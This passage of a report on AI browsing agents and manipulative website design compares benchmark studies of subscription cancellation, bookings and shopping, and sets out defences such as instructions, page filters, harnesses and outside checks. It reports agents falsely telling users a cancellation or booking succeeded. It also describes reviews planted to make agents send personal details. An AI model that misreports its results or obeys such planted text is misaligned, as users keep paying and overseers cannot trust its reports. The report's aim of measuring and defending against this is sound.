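- a page with a discount, a one-month pause, and a refusal button that reads "No thanks, I'd rather pay full price elsewhere"
- an optional exit survey

Liu ran the obstructed version under two sets of instructions. In both, the user wrote "Please cancel my" followed by the name of the service. In one, the user had also told the agent in advance to refuse offers, discounts, pauses and downgrades. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and each made 79 attempts under each set of instructions.

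| Outcome | With the advance rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,343 | 1,343 |
| Agent accepted an offer | 0 | 58 |
| Agent chose a pause | 0 | 110 |

Three models account for all but one of the 168 retentions. Gemma-4-E2B accepted an offer or a pause every time, Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B did so in 84% of attempts, and Qwen3.5-2B in 28%. The overall retention rate of 12.5% therefore describes none of the models well. Most models treated a request to cancel as a refusal of any alternative.

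The zero in the other column is weaker evidence about any single model, since an agent that accepts offers 4% of the time could accept none in 79 attempts. Even with the rule, about 120 attempts failed to cancel, judging by each model's cancellation rate. Most of these failures occurred because the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, never completed the obstructed process. It completed only 28% of cancellations on the control, so the added pages explain only some of its failures.

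Across both sets of instructions, 440 obstructed attempts ended without a cancellation. In 184 of them, the agent told the user that the subscription was cancelled. Qwen3.5-0.8B produced 108 of these false reports, but more capable models produced them too. Gemma-4-26B-A4B failed 13 times and gpt-oss-20B seven times, and both reported success after every failure.

Retention and false reports mostly came from different models. Gemma-4-E2B and Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B accounted for about 145 of the 168 retentions but only 11 of the 184 false reports. A tester who counted only accepted offers would have passed Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which never accepted one but made 13 false reports.

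Liu's test has some limits as a guide to real websites. It combines several obstacles, so it can't show which of them stopped an agent. Its pages contain only text, and none requires a phone call or login code.

### "Recommended" fields and ticked boxes

Most of Liu's benchmark concerns bookings, from flights to plumbers. Each of its 192 booking situations has a control and nine variants that each change one thing. In one variant, the checkout form has two extra fields, marked "recommended", for details that the service doesn't need. The user has told the agent to share only what the service needs.

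The extra fields raised the share of attempts in which agents sent an unneeded detail from 2.4% to 58%. The share in which they sent a particularly sensitive detail, such as a Social Security number or a health condition, rose from 1.9% to 24%. A company that wants data may get more of it from a polite suggestion on a form than from any amount of obstruction.

In another variant, the form came with a paid extra already selected. An agent that didn't mention extras in its booking kept the selection. When the user didn't want the extra, agents bought it in 11.3% of bookings, compared with none in the control. When the user did want it, the ticked box helped, because agents forgot the extra in 22% of bookings instead of 40%. A tester who tried only unwanted extras would miss this benefit, though it doesn't excuse a company that ticks the box for everyone. Both results show that the agents tended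 to accept whatever the page had selected, whether or not it suited the user.

### Why obstruction stops agents in one study but not in another

Obstruction appears far more effective in some studies than in others. Cuvin and colleagues found it highly effective against agents. They built 600 tasks on artificial websites, each with one dark pattern and a control version without it, and took another 100 from archived copies of real websites. On the controls, the six main agents completed at least 98.7% of attempts and never triggered the unwanted outcome. On the artificial websites with dark patterns, the agents fell for the pattern in 60% to 79% of attempts, compared with 31% for people who had received no warning. For obstruction, the range was 86% to 100% for agents, compared with 44% for people.

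TrickyArena, a set of test websites that Ersoy and colleagues built, gave more mixed results. It has 14 dark patterns across a shop, a news site, a music service and a health portal. Obstruction was again the most effective category, with a success rate of 52%, compared with 41% for single dark patterns overall. But its success rate ranged from 13% against the agent Agent-E to 94% against the agent Skyvern.

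Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They first tested six agents without human supervision on 16 dark patterns, with one task for each. One pattern, "adding steps", required the agent to take unnecessary steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two commercial agents, Claude Computer Use and OpenAI's Operator, all got through them.

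The studies were measuring different things:

| Study | What the obstacle is | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues | A subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel, or a page that hides what a shopper needs to compare prices | The dark pattern achieves its aim, even if the agent also finishes the task |
| Ersoy and colleagues | Mainly pop-ups with a one-click "accept" and a refusal behind "more options" | The agent accepts |
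| Tang and colleagues | Extra steps that everyone must complete | The agent doesn't finish the task |
| Liu | Extra pages before a cancellation takes effect | The subscription continues, or the agent misreports the result |

In Tang and colleagues' test, an agent failed only if it gave up or got lost, and extra clicks don't tire an agent. In TrickyArena, an agent could complete the user's task perfectly and still fail by accepting cookies. Accepting them closed the pop-up and let the agent continue shopping, while refusing them took an extra click that brought it no closer to a purchase.

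Cuvin and colleagues' obstruction category is harder to interpret because its 86% to 100% result combines difficult cancellation with hidden prices. An agent that picks the wrong product because it couldn't see a price lacks information, and more persistence would not necessarily help. They also stopped every attempt after 15 steps, which could have cut off an agent that was still working through a slow cancellation. Nearly all of the evidence comes from 80 artificial obstruction tasks, and only five of the real websites involved obstruction.

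### Effort on and off the task's path

These results may arise because agents do the work a task requires but skip steps that only protect the user. In one task described by Tang and colleagues, a website had already ticked a box that shared the user's information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noticed the box and left it ticked. One agent reasoned that it was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one." In another task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed a duplicate item that the website had added to the cart and paid for it anyway. The agents could complete the purchase without unticking the box or removing the item.

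Liu's results support the same conclusion. Nine of the 17 models completed every obstructed cancellation, with or without the advance rule. But in 22% of ordinary bookings, with no steering, agents sent a detail that the user had told them to ask about first. The service nearly always needed the detail, so the agent's only mistake was usually not asking. Asking would have respected the user's wishes but would not have helped complete the booking.

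Tang and colleagues' examples come from only a few attempts on websites with no clean version. Both commercial agents also stopped to ask the user about the ticked box, which Tang and colleagues attribute to safeguards the companies built in. Developers can evidently change whether an agent skips corrective steps.

Saving effort doesn't explain the results for Liu's "recommended" fields well, because filling in two extra fields takes more work than leaving them blank. Those agents seem to have treated everything on the form as part of the task.

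Li and colleagues' shopping benchmark is the best test of friction on its own. It has nine artificial marketplaces and eight mechanisms for steering shoppers, each of which can be turned on or off separately. The researchers tested one model from each of five families on 52 purchases, three times each. With all eight mechanisms off, agents bought the best product for the user in 78.6% of attempts. With all eight on, they did so in 17.3%, although the products and prices were the same.

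To see how much each mechanism contributed, Li and colleagues turned them on one at a time for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, set to spend little effort on reasoning:

| Steering | Best product bought, out of 60 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Sponsored products near the top | 38 |
| The platform's preferred products ranked first | 45 |
| Part of the price shown later | 50 |
| Extras and bundles already selected | 54 |
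| Discount labels and reference prices | 56 |
| Friction | 57 |
| Badges and prominent ratings | 58 |
| Low-stock and popularity messages | 59 |
| All eight | 31 |

Friction here meant extra steps to reach products the platform didn't favour or to undo a default selection, which are the corrective steps that agents are expected to skip. The agent lost three of 60 purchases to this friction, few enough that the loss could be due to chance. The newer model may be more careful than the ones Tang and colleagues tested, or the request may have been clearer. Li and colleagues' tasks did not include cancellation, so the result doesn't show that a long cancellation process would be harmless.

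A tempting place to stop may affect an agent more than the number of steps. In a harder version of the shopping test, each catalogue had 2,112 products over 88 pages, and the best product was never on the first page. Without steering, GPT-5.6 Sol, now set to reason at length, bought the best product in 90% of attempts, so it could find products beyond the first page. With steering, it failed in all 50 attempts, each time stopping on the first page and buying a product that met the user's basic requirements but wasn't the best.

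The pause button in Liu's cancellation test may work in much the same way, since it lets an agent stop with something that looks like a result. Tang and colleagues' added steps offered no such ending, which could be why the agents kept going. This is only a guess from separate experiments, but a tester could check it with four versions of the same cancellation process:

| | No pause offered | Pause offered |
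|---|---|---|
| **Two pages** | Control | Temptation only |
| **Six pages** | Effort only | Both |

If the effort of a long process causes the failures, agents should fail in both six-page versions. If the pause offer causes them, agents should fail wherever a pause is available, even in a short process. If agents fail only when a long process also offers a pause, they are taking the pause to avoid the remaining pages.

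A similar comparison would help explain why agents leave pre-ticked boxes ticked. The tester could give some agents only the shopping task and tell others to also untick any box that shares data. If the second group reliably unticks the box and the first group doesn't, the extra click isn't the obstacle, and the first group probably didn't treat unticking the box as part of the task.

The effect of steering also depends on how hard the task is. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 22 of 60 purchases to sponsored placement, but in Liu's bookings sponsored placement raised purchases of the promoted option only from 11% to 12%. Liu's agents chose from six options with all prices visible, while Li and colleagues' agents had about 70 products to search. Liu suggests that the short list and a clear instruction to choose the cheapest suitable option may partly explain the small effect.

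### Whether more capable agents resist better

Cuvin and colleagues concluded that more capable models are easier to manipulate, but Liu found that they generally do better, as did Li and colleagues. The disagreement matters when choosing an agent because, if Cuvin and colleagues are right, upgrading to a more capable model could make the agent easier to manipulate.

The strongest evidence for Cuvin and colleagues' view comes from four sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5-VL. Size is in billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The last column is calculated from the two before it:

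| Model size | Reached the user's goal | Fell for the dark pattern | Did neither, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 11.7% | 43.8% | 44.5% |
| 7 billion | 11.5% | 58.8% | 29.7% |
| 32 billion | 23.2% | 72.6% | 4.2% |
| 72 billion | 38.6% | 73.7% | 0% |

(Cuvin and colleagues' main text gives 38.5% instead of 43.8% for the smallest model.)

An agent could both complete the task and fall for the dark pattern, for instance by buying the right flowers with an unwanted vase, so the last column is a minimum. The smallest model did neither in at least 44.5% of its attempts. A model that can't use the checkout can't buy the vase either, but this scoring counts its failure as resistance. Among attempts that ended in success, manipulation or both, the 3-billion-parameter model fell for the dark pattern at least 79% of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter model at least 74%. Both true rates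 could be higher, so these numbers don't show which model resisted better.

Ersoy and colleagues make this problem visible by sorting attempts into four outcomes. The agents below all used the same model, GPT-4o, and met one dark pattern at a time:

| Agent | Finished, fell for it | Finished, avoided it | Failed, fell for it | Failed, avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserUse | 46.2% | 13.6% | 23.1% | 17.0% |
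| Skyvern | 40.5% | 15.9% | 31.8% | 11.7% |
| DoBrowser | 29.5% | 16.3% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 5.7% | 12.9% | 25.8% | 55.7% |
| Agent-E | 8.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% | 66.3% |
| WebArena | 5.0% | 17.9% | 9.9% | 67.2% |

Agent-E and WebArena avoided most dark patterns, but usually without finishing the task. Ersoy and colleagues watched 50 recordings of such failures by the three weakest agents. In most, the agent got stuck or broke down before the dark pattern could do any harm.

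That explains only part of the difference, because even among finished tasks, BrowserUse fell for the dark pattern in 77% and WebArena in 22%. The weaker agents may have finished only the tasks with easily avoided traps, or the stronger ones may have cleared anything in their way too readily. Every agent used GPT-4o, so the differences come from the software around the model and don't show whether a more capable model would help.

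Greater capability, such as more room to reason, does not always protect an agent from dark patterns. When Cuvin and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text), the share of attempts in which it fell for dark patterns rose from 57.7% to 71.2%, and the share in which it reached the user's goal fell from 38.5% to 26.9%. The model rarely failed outright at either limit, so outright failure cannot explain the change.

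In one example, a model had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged shoppers to get a particular one before it was gone. When allowed only 256 reasoning tokens, the model dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different fryer. With the largest allowance, it closed the pop-up, later reconsidered it as a possible sign of quality, and bought the advertised fryer. OpenAI's o3's behavior hardly changed with more reasoning.

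Li and colleagues found that more reasoning helped a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On their general shopping site, with all eight steering mechanisms on, it bought the best product in 51.7% of attempts at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. It had already solved every task at low effort without steering, so the improvement must come from resisting the steering better.

Their comparison of model sizes is harder to interpret. At low effort, the three GPT-5.6 models scored 0%, 11.7% and 51.7% in order of size, but a model can also score zero because it can't do the task. Liu's scores have the same weakness. Success required a correct purchase, proper handling of data and an accurate report, and it rose with size in both the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, though not at every step. A small model that loops until it runs out of time fails all three requirements without being steered.

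In Liu's tests of obstructed cancellation, agents had to get past four retention devices in a row. With the advance rule, Qwen3.5-0.8B never succeeded, the 2-billion-parameter version succeeded in 82% of attempts, and every larger Qwen3.5 model succeeded every time. These models needed fairly little ability to cancel with the rule, but size alone did not guarantee success. Without the rule, Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters, cancelled in only 16% of attempts.

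Much of the dispute may come down to when the models appeared:

| Study | Models tested | When the models came out | What counts as doing well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two commercial agents | 2024 to early 2025 | Avoiding the dark pattern |
| Ersoy and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2024 to mid-2025 | Finishing the task and avoiding the dark pattern, scored separately |
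| Cuvin and colleagues | GPT-4o to GPT-5, with Claude, Gemini and open-weight models | 2024 to late 2025 | Reaching the goal and avoiding the dark pattern, scored separately |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o to GPT-5.6, with models from other families | Late 2024 to July 2026 | Buying the single best product |
| Liu | 17 open-weight models | August 2025 to August 2026 | Getting everything right, including the report |

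GPT-5, from August 2025, did badly in both studies that tested it. It fell for 70.8% of Cuvin and colleagues' artificial dark patterns. Under Li and colleagues' full steering, neither it nor its two smaller versions ever bought the best product, so size made no difference in that generation. The improvement begins with GPT-5.5, from April 2026, which was released too late for Cuvin and colleagues to test. Their warning may therefore be too pessimistic about the agents of 2026, even if it was right about those of 2025.

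The newer results are more relevant to someone choosing an agent today, but they come from a different kind of test. Every price and label in Li and colleagues' marketplaces was true, whereas Cuvin and colleagues' websites could also use trick questions and invented claims about popularity. No one has shown that GPT-5.6 would resist those tactics equally well. Liu tested only open-weight models, with extended reasoning switched off or set low, so the cancellation results don't cover the leading commercial agents.

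None of the five studies tested the most capable models on sale in December 2026. The closest they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, is five months old. A company or consumer group that wants to recommend an agent should rerun the steered task and its control on the exact product people will use, and repeat both after each update. The tests should also include a long search or a long cancellation, because under full steering GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 90% of attempts in the smaller catalogues but never in the largest ones.

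## How to protect an agent from being steered

A builder can defend an agent before it opens a website, while it reads and decides, and after it finishes. Writing a clearer instruction takes very little effort, so it makes sense to start there and add other defences where tests show the agent still fails.

The table gives the main measured effects in percentage points. The rows come from different tests, so a larger number does not always mean a better defence.

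| Defence | Outcome | Without it | With it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about dark patterns in the prompt (Cuvin and colleagues) | Fell for the dark pattern | 75% | 63% | −12 |
| A second model that names the kind of dark pattern (Cuvin and colleagues) | Fell for the dark pattern | 75% | 46% | −29 |
| Instructions for a particular trap (Ersoy and colleagues) | Fell for the dark pattern | 63% or 75% | 43% | −20 or −32 |
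| Checklist (Liu, two models) | Got everything right | 40% and 23% | 49% and 28% | +9 and +5 |
| Page filter (Liu, same models) | Got everything right | 40% and 23% | 45% and 26% | +5 and +4 |
| Fixed goal and a check before buying (Li and colleagues) | Bought the best product | 12% | 67% | +55 |
| The same advice as a prompt (Li and colleagues) | Bought the best product | 12% | 30% | +18 |

### State the goal and the refusals

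A user who wants to cancel should tell the agent what to refuse as well as what to do. In Liu's cancellation test, no agent accepted an offer or a pause when the user had ruled them out in advance. The same instruction also helped OLMo-3.1-32B, which had hardly ever accepted an offer without it. That agent cancelled in 78% of attempts with the instruction, compared with 42% without it.

An agent told to refuse every offer will turn down discounts that some users would have liked. Those users could set a condition instead, such as "keep the subscription only if the price drops below $5 a month for a full year". Nobody has tested how well agents apply such a condition.

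Agents that remember past instructions may still hold one the user has since changed. When Liu added an old preference that conflicted with a newer one, the share of bookings that broke the newer preference barely changed, from 19% to 21%. Repeating the requirement halfway through a task cut bookings of the cheapest but unsuitable option from 14.4% to 4.2% of attempts, but agents chose a more expensive, top-rated option about as often as before.

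General warnings protect an agent less than a concrete refusal does. Cuvin and colleagues gave four models definitions and examples of dark patterns and told them to avoid such designs. They report an average reduction of 12% (in percentage points), or about 16% in relative terms. The warnings helped most against false urgency and claims about what other shoppers were doing. In one failure, the agent pressed a button labelled "TLDR: ACCEPT" after joking that nobody reads terms and conditions.

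Ersoy and colleagues tried warnings at three levels of detail. The most detailed addressed a particular trap, for instance by telling the agent to choose "more options" and then "I don't want benefits". Agents still fell for the dark patterns 43% of the time. The paper reports a 31.8% reduction without saying whether this is relative or in percentage points. The starting rate was about 63% if the reduction is relative, or about 75% if it is in points. The test covered only two scenarios.

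Such detailed instructions also require someone to know the trap beforehand. A user can write "refuse every discount and pause" without having seen the website, so that kind of instruction is more useful on unfamiliar sites.

Liu's checklist is more specific than a general warning but less detailed than a full instruction. Before every action, the agent had to check that it was following the newest instruction, treating promotions and reviews as untrusted, sharing only necessary details, choosing extras deliberately, asking for approval when the user's rules required it, and reporting accurately. The checklist produced the largest improvement of any defence in the study, but it closed only 15% of the gap between Gemma-4-26B-A4B and a simple program that got every booking right.

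### Filter or flag the page

A filter removes material before it reaches the model. Liu's filter removed promotional labels, banners, reviews and optional form fields. The share of bookings that sent the provider an unneeded detail fell from 8.8% to 0.3% for Gemma-4-26B-A4B and from 9.9% to 2.9% for Qwen3.5-9B.

Overall success rose much less, and the gain for Qwen3.5-9B may be due to chance. Cleaning up the page cannot make an agent ask before it sends a detail that the user wants to control. Liu tested the filter and the checklist separately, so their combined effect is unknown. If the two gains added up, Gemma-4-26B-A4B would still get only about 54% of bookings right.

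Filtering out reviews also protects against text written for the agent rather than for shoppers. Some reviews in Liu's test asked AI assistants to put two personal details in the notes to the provider. At least one detail reached the provider in 41% of attempts, compared with 0.7% without such a review. But the filter also removes honest reviews, which someone looking for a reliable plumber needs. A filter that hid every offer on a cancellation page would also have hidden Microsoft's cheaper Classic plan from Australian subscribers.

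Giving the model less visual information can have a similar effect. Cuvin and colleagues tested one model, GLM-4.5V, with labelled screenshots and then with only the accessibility tree. With the screenshots, 65% of dark patterns steered it, compared with 45% without them, while its success rate fell by five percentage points. Ersoy and colleagues found that adding screenshots made two agents more susceptible but a third, DoBrowser, less so, so builders have to test this setting on their own agent.

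A builder can also have a second model inspect the page and warn the agent, without removing anything. In Cuvin and colleagues' test, the second model named the kind of dark pattern in its warning and advised the agent on how to avoid it. The reported 28.6% reduction is again in percentage points, which is about 38% in relative terms.

That result is optimistic because the researchers always supplied the correct warning. In a separate test, models found the dark patterns at some point in 63% to 73% of tasks. If the warning helps only in those tasks, the average reduction shrinks from 29 points to about 19. It could shrink further if the warning arrives after the agent has pressed the wrong button. False alarms would also cause problems, which the test did not measure.

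The advice in a warning also matters. The warning about obstruction told the agent to avoid situations that are difficult to exit. This might stop the agent from starting a subscription, but it gives little help when the user already has one and wants to cancel. The second model's warnings generally helped less with dark patterns that take several steps to get around.

A builder should not count on an agent becoming suspicious unprompted. GLM-4.5V fell for 65% of the dark patterns when Cuvin and colleagues told it that it was visiting "evilwebsitetryingtotrickyou.com", and 67% when they gave the address as "shoppingwebsite.com".

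### Structure the decision

Li and colleagues got much larger gains by changing how the agent reached a decision. They first looked for the points at which shopping agents went wrong, and found three weaknesses:

- **Agents stopped searching too early.** When the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot, the number of attempts in which agents looked at it rose from 45 to 60 out of 60. The number in which they bought it rose from 0 to 48.
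- **Agents invented priorities.** If a user wanted a laptop that was both light and long-lasting, agents tended to favour whichever quality the user had mentioned first. With one order, 45 of 50 purchases were the best inspected product on the first quality. When the researchers reversed the order, 41 of 50 were best on the other quality.
- **Agents treated uncertain facts as settled.** When the full price appeared only on the product page, GPT-5.6 Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 attempts.

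The researchers then built a harness, software around the model that controls how it works. Before the agent starts browsing, the model turns the request into a list of requirements, preferences and any priorities the user stated. The list stays fixed for the rest of the task. Before buying, the agent can call a checking tool. To pass the check, the agent must submit every product still in contention and quote the page text showing how many products there are. A missing or contradictory fact blocks approval.

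GPT-5.6 Terra bought the best product in 40 of 60 attempts with the harness, compared with 7 without it. A prompt that gave the same advice raised the number only to 18. The agent ran 2.2 times as long as usual with the prompt and 2.6 times as long with the harness, so the longer running time alone cannot explain the difference.

Checking before buying seems to matter more than writing down the goal, at least in a long search. In the catalogues of 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol had never found the best product under steering. With the full harness, it succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with ten with the checking tool alone and one with the fixed list alone. The samples are small, but the gap between ten and one is hard to dismiss. The researchers also noticed that agents sometimes searched more widely just because the tool was available.

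The harness more than doubles the number of steps, which is easier to justify for a laptop than for a packet of bin bags. It has also been tested only on purchases. For a cancellation, a builder could define "finished" as the subscription being set not to renew, and block the agent's final report until the account page shows this. A pause would fail that check, just as a second-best laptop fails the check before buying. This is a reasonable extension, but it needs its own test.

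### Train the model

A harness helps only if the model can carry out its instructions. The smaller Qwen3.5-27B bought the best product in none of 48 attempts without the harness and in two with it.

Li and colleagues therefore trained this model in two stages, starting with successful examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had produced in a separate artificial shop. They then let the trained model shop for laptops on one of the test sites and recorded what GPT-5.6 Sol would have done at each point, including after the smaller model's mistakes. Perfect examples alone rarely show a model how to recover from mistakes such as opening the wrong page.

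On products other than laptops, the trained model with the harness succeeded in 11 of 48 attempts (22.9%), up from 4.2%, but it still failed more than three times out of four. On a lodging website it had not trained on, it succeeded in two of 12 attempts, compared with none for the untrained model. Someone who needs a dependable agent now would do better with a stronger model in the same harness. Training is more attractive for people who want a small model that runs on their own computer and keeps their data there.

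### Ask the user when the answer matters

Liu counts a question as necessary in three cases: the user has not settled a preference, the service needs a detail that the user wants to control, or the price is above the user's approval limit. All other questions count as a burden.

The best model in that study, Gemma-4-31B, asked 82% of the necessary questions and about three unnecessary ones per 100 bookings. Most models did much worse. When the user's notes said "Ask me before you book one", agents asked in only 46% of attempts.

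Telling agents to ask whenever they were unsure raised success by three or four percentage points, a gain that may be due to chance. Telling them not to bother the user lowered success by four points for both models tested. A builder who wants fewer interruptions should therefore remove unnecessary questions without discouraging useful ones.

When a user directly asks an agent to cancel and the agent has a rule against accepting offers, it normally does not need to ask the user anything else. It does need to ask if it finds something the user may not know about, such as an exit fee, a second subscription or the deletion of stored files.

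People do not always give the right answer when an agent asks. Tang and colleagues had 22 people complete eight tasks alone and oversee OpenAI's Operator in eight others by watching recordings of it. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as refusal.

Overseers avoided ten of the 16 dark patterns more often than people working alone did, and four equally often. (The paper's text lists 14 improvements, but its figures show ten.) Avoidance of the other two fell, from 40% to 25% for forced registration, where a website misleads people into thinking they need an account, and from 100% to 91% for false claims about other customers. Only about 11 people faced each pattern in each condition, so one or two people's results could explain either fall.

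Much of the improvement may have come from Operator rather than from the people watching it. In the earlier test without supervision, Operator had avoided 11 of the patterns by itself and stopped to ask about the other five. Averaging the published rates for these two groups gives the following:

| Dark patterns | People working alone | People overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that Operator had avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |
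| The five that it had asked about | 33% | 54% |

Oversight still helped with the five difficult patterns, but people failed to avoid them nearly half the time.

Overseers also noticed less manipulation. When asked whether they had seen anything manipulative, they answered "no" 66% of the time, compared with 59% when working alone. Some ignored everything on the page except the product the agent had chosen. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

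A useful question includes the facts needed to answer it, as in "Cancelling today costs $15, but cancelling after 3 March is free. Which do you want?" Asking only "May I continue?" invites people to say yes without considering that choice.

*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes an agent that handles routine choices in cookie notices and asks the user only about uncertain or risky ones. It would start from a short profile of the user's attitude to privacy, so one person's agent might accept visitor statistics on news sites, while another's would reject all tracking by outside companies. The user could review the reasons for each decision and reverse it. If even the minimum consent seemed too risky, the agent would suggest another website.

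This proposal has no working system or test results. Its main difficulty is that the agent has to recognise when it is uncertain. Liu's agents skipped more than half of the questions that users had explicitly told them to ask, so an agent that must decide for itself when to ask could easily miss more. The profile would also be sensitive data, so Freiberger wants it to stay on the user's device.

### Check the result outside the agent

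An agent's report is weak evidence that it did the job. Agents in Liu's tests falsely reported cancellations and also claimed 795 bookings they had never confirmed. One model, OLMo-3.1-32B, made 678 of those booking claims.

A builder can catch such errors with ordinary software that reopens the account page after the agent finishes and reads the subscription's status. The software should not take the agent's summary as input, since it could then repeat the agent's mistake. If the status is still "active" or "paused", the software should send the agent back or alert the user.

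None of the studies measured how much this check would help. Users would learn that a cancellation had failed while they still had time to act before the next payment, but the agent would not become better at cancelling.

### Friction inside the agent

Confirmation rules can create a new friction asymmetry between the user and the agent, even when no website obstructs cancellation. Suppose an agent may spend up to $50 without asking but must ask before it ends any subscription. The user tells it to start ten subscriptions at $10 a month, and later to end them all. The agent starts all ten without asking. If the user then answers only seven of the ten confirmation requests, the other three subscriptions continue, at a total cost of $30 a month.

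Spending limits can also miss the full cost of a subscription. The European newspaper in the trial experiment charged €0.99 at first, which would fall under almost any limit, but a reader who stayed for a year would have paid more than €350. An approval limit should apply to everything the user will owe if they do nothing, not just today's payment.

It makes sense for an agent to ask more questions when the user could lose more. The agent should confirm before starting a subscription that renews automatically, because the charges continue if the user forgets about it. It does not need to confirm before cancelling a film service at the user's request, since the user has already decided and can rejoin. It may need to confirm before cancelling a backup service, because the company could delete the user's files.

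The commercial agents that Tang and colleagues tested in 2025 mostly leaned towards caution about new commitments:

| Agent | When it asked the user |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator | Before placing an order, sending an email, creating an account or sharing the user's location |
| Claude Computer Use | Before accepting terms of service |
| General models running in the BrowserUse software | No built-in confirmation rule; they stopped only when they could not finish the task |

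According to Tang and colleagues, the two commercial agents' safety policies also covered payments and confirming subscriptions, but they do not describe a rule for cancelling a subscription. The companies have changed their agents since then, so a buyer should test the current version. The buyer can ask the agent to start a free trial, accept a pause, share a phone number and cancel, then count how often it asks for confirmation for each request. If cancelling takes more confirmations than starting the trial, the settings favour spending.

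### One cancellation from instruction to proof

Suppose a film subscription costs $12 a month and renews on the 14th. On 3 March, the user gives the agent this instruction:

> Cancel my film subscription so it doesn't renew on 14 March. I can keep watching until then. Refuse every discount, pause, downgrade and free month. Skip optional surveys, and don't change anything else on my account. If cancelling would cost money or end any other service, stop and ask me. When you've finished, open the account page again and tell me what it shows. Send me the confirmation and the end date. If you can't finish, tell me which page you stopped on.

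The instruction states when access should end because some companies let users either cancel immediately or stop the next renewal. It also defines success as something the user can check. The pages below follow the obstructed process in Liu's test, with further checks at the end.

| Stage | What should happen | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Account page | The agent notes the plan, the price and the renewal date | Cancelling the wrong subscription |
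| Warning about lost benefits | It presses "Continue to cancel", not "Keep my benefits" | Leaving with the subscription intact |
| Discount and pause | It refuses both | Accepting a substitute for cancellation |
| Exit survey | It leaves the survey blank and continues | Stopping one page too early |
| Confirmation page | It saves the page and the end date | Having no proof in a later dispute |
| Account page, opened again | Separate software reads the status | A false report of success |
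| Card statement | The user looks for new charges | A company that keeps billing after confirming |

On the offer page, an agent that takes the refusal button's wording literally might hesitate to click it, because the user has said nothing about paying full price elsewhere. The pause button looks harmless by comparison. But the user's instruction requires the refusal button, since only that button turns down both offers.

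The exit survey is risky mainly because an agent can mistake it for the end of the cancellation process. Agents in Liu's test wrote in the survey in only 19 attempts and never included a personal detail. But if an agent stops at the survey and reports success, the user keeps paying for a subscription they think is cancelled. The confirmation page comes after the survey, so requiring proof from that page catches the mistake.

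Liu's test ended with the agent's report and did not cover later charges. In this example, the user should check the card on 15 March and again on 15 April. The second check is needed because a one-month pause would also prevent the March charge but let billing resume on 14 April. A bank alert for payments to the film company would catch either charge without relying on the user's memory or the agent. If a charge appears, the user can send the company the saved confirmation and ask for a refund, then dispute the payment with the card issuer if the company refuses.

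## How to keep refusal and cancellation open to agents

An agent that resists every steering trick still fails if the website blocks it from finishing the task. Suppose a meal-kit company lets a user's agent choose a plan and pay for it. Six months later, the agent tries to cancel, and the site shows it a CAPTCHA or tells the customer to phone. The user then has to handle the cancellation personally.

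To find this kind of obstacle, a tester needs both a person and an agent to join and to cancel:

Extra barrier to leaving = (person cancels − agent cancels) − (person joins − agent joins)

Suppose people complete 98% of sign-ups and 95% of cancellations, while agents complete 90% and 40%. Agents trail people by 8 percentage points when signing up and by 55 when cancelling, so the extra barrier to cancelling is 47 points. The tester should also record what stopped each agent, because an agent can fail by getting lost, which doesn't show that the site blocked it.

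Websites now routinely block automated visitors. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of the world's internet traffic, moved in July 2025 to block AI crawlers unless a site permits them. This policy doesn't show how often websites stop agents from cancelling, because a crawler collects pages for an AI company, whereas a user's agent logs in to one person's account at that person's request. The best-documented block on users' agents is Amazon's, but that dispute is about shopping, not cancellation.

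### What shopping protocols let an agent do

An agent doesn't always have to click through web pages. Several companies have published protocols, shared sets of commands that let an agent deal with a shop's computers directly, with no pop-ups or faint grey links in the way. Stripe, a payments company, built the Agentic Commerce Protocol with OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* sets out how ChatGPT buys something with it:

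1. ChatGPT opens a checkout session, and the shop replies with the contents of the cart.
2. ChatGPT sends any changes to the items, delivery or discounts, and the shop returns the updated cart each time.
3. ChatGPT completes the checkout, and the shop confirms the order.
4. The shop sends updates as the order progresses.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol also has a "cancel" command, but its documentation limits the command to checkouts the buyer has not completed. Cancelling frees the stock the shop was holding. After payment, the shop handles refunds and disputed charges itself and tells ChatGPT when their status changes, according to OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*.

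The Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google launched with Shopify and several retailers, goes a little further. Its *Order Capability* has standard labels for events after a sale, including "return", "refund" and "cancellation". These labels describe changes to an order, but an agent can't necessarily request those changes. Shopify's *Order MCP*, which implements this part of the protocol, gives agents only one tool, which fetches the current state of an order.

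| Task | What these specifications provide |
|---|---|
| Buy | Commands to open, change and complete a checkout |
| Abandon a purchase before paying | A command to cancel the checkout |
| Follow an order | Updates from the shop, and a tool to look the order up |
| Return goods or get a refund | A record of the result, while the shop handles the request |
| End a subscription | None of the commands above does this |

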